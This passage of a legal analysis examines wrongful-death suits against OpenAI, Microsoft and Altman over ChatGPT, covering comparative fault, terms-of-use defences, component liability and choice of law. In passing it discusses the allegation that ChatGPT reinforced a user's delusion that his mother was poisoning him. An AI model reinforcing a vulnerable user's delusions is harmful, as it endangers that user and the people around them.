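If a California jury found Soelberg 70 percent at fault for his own death and OpenAI 30 percent, his estate would still recover damages, but a $1 million award would fall to $300,000.

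Adams was not responsible for her son's actions, but his share of the fault could still cost her family money. Under Proposition 51, which California voters passed in 1986, a defendant pays only its own percentage of non-economic losses, such as the loss of a grandmother's company. It can owe all of the economic losses. Suppose a jury found $200,000 in economic losses and $5 million in non-economic losses, and again put OpenAI's share at 30 percent:

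$200,000 + (0.30 × $5,000,000) = $1,700,000

Soelberg would be responsible for the other $3.5 million, and the bank has not sued his estate. Adams was 83 and retired, so most of her family's losses are probably non-economic. The jury's division of fault could therefore matter as much as its decision on liability.

California also bars some negligence claims by people injured while committing a felony, but only if a court has convicted them. Soelberg died before anyone could charge him, so this rule probably does not prevent Lyons from suing.

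### Can OpenAI rely on its terms of use?

OpenAI argued in *Raine* that the teenager had misused ChatGPT. Its terms required users under 18 to have a parent's permission and barred all users from using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm or bypassing safety measures, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Court Filing Cites Adam Raine's ChatGPT Rule Violations as Potential Cause*. OpenAI also cited a clause stating that use of ChatGPT is "at your sole risk" and that users should not rely on it as their only source of truth, Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit* reported.

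Most of the misuse defence fits Soelberg poorly. He was an adult, and his public chats do not show him asking how to kill himself or tricking the model into ignoring its rules. In California, misuse normally defeats a product claim only if the maker could not have foreseen it. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT since 2023 to respond to people in distress, so it can hardly argue that it never expected them to confide in ChatGPT.

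The warning against relying on ChatGPT's replies could help OpenAI more. Soelberg had arguably agreed not to treat ChatGPT as his only authority on whether his mother was poisoning him. But a general warning about accuracy does not cover the risk that a chatbot may strengthen a delusion, and someone with a delusion may be unable to check its replies sensibly. California courts generally refuse to enforce clauses that waive strict liability for injuries from defective products, or liability for gross negligence. The clause might still limit a claim by Lyons for ordinary negligence.

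Adams never accepted OpenAI's terms, so they cannot waive her estate's claims. OpenAI could still cite them to show how it told Soelberg to use ChatGPT. The terms also sent most user disputes to private arbitration, but there is no public report that OpenAI has tried to move the Soelberg suit there.

### Microsoft and Altman

Microsoft, a defendant only in the Adams suit, can argue that it did not make ChatGPT. The bank could cite *Garcia* in reply. Garcia also sued Google, alleging that it had contributed technology to Character.AI and given the company access to essential computing infrastructure. According to Winston & Strawn, Conway held that Google could be liable as the maker of a component because Garcia had alleged that it "substantially participated" in integrating its models into the product.

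Microsoft invested in OpenAI and supplied computing power, but the model was OpenAI's. That weakens the comparison with Google, since Garcia said Google's own AI technology went into the product. The bank's more distinctive allegation is that Microsoft reviewed GPT-4o and approved its release. A company that takes on safety work for another can owe a duty to the people that work is meant to protect.

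Microsoft could cite *Artiglio v. Corning* (1998), in which the California Supreme Court refused to hold Dow Chemical responsible for breast implants made by Dow Corning, which it partly owned. Dow Chemical had tested silicone compounds years earlier, but the court found that this research did not create a duty to women who later received implants. The bank would have to show that Microsoft's role was more direct, for instance that OpenAI could not have released GPT-4o without its approval.

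Altman is a defendant in both suits. A chief executive is not personally liable for everything his company does wrong, but he can be liable for wrongs he directs or takes part in. The allegation that he overrode the safety team therefore matters more to the claims against him than the general claim that OpenAI rushed its testing. His defence would be much stronger if the records show that he chose a launch date without hearing any objection. He joined OpenAI's general denial in *Raine*, but neither he nor Microsoft has publicly set out a separate defence in the Connecticut cases.

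### Would California or Connecticut law apply?

No public filing in either suit addresses which state's law governs the deaths. OpenAI has raised a similar issue over Tumbler Ridge, where it argued that British Columbia's courts were "best suited" to decide questions of the province's law and policy. Weichel (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* that the company also pointed to witnesses and records there. OpenAI would struggle to argue that a California court is the wrong place for the Soelberg suit, because it has already argued that another California court should hear the dispute. However, a California court can apply another state's law.

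California judges first ask whether the two states' laws differ on the disputed point. If they do, and both states have an interest in applying their own law, the judge decides which state's interest would be harmed more if its law were not applied. The place of injury often carries great weight, which favours Connecticut law. The estates can reply that OpenAI designed GPT-4o in California, and Lyons can add that OpenAI's terms specify California law.

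| Issue | California | Connecticut |
|---|---|---|
| The dead person was mostly at fault | Damages fall by that person's share | A negligence claim fails, but a product claim can continue with lower damages |
| Someone else killed intentionally | A negligent company pays only its share of non-economic losses | A negligent company generally cannot shift damages to the killer |
| Losses in a wrongful death claim | The heirs' loss of support, care and company | Mainly the dead person's own losses, including lost enjoyment of life |
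| Punitive damages | No fixed cap | At most twice the compensatory damages in product cases |

If ChatGPT were not a product and a jury put more than half the blame for Soelberg's suicide on Soelberg himself, Lyons's negligence claim would fail under Connecticut law but survive under California law. In the Adams suit, Connecticut law could help the bank, because it could stop OpenAI from reducing a negligence award by blaming Soelberg for an intentional killing. OpenAI may therefore want Connecticut law to apply in Lyons's case but not in the Adams suit.
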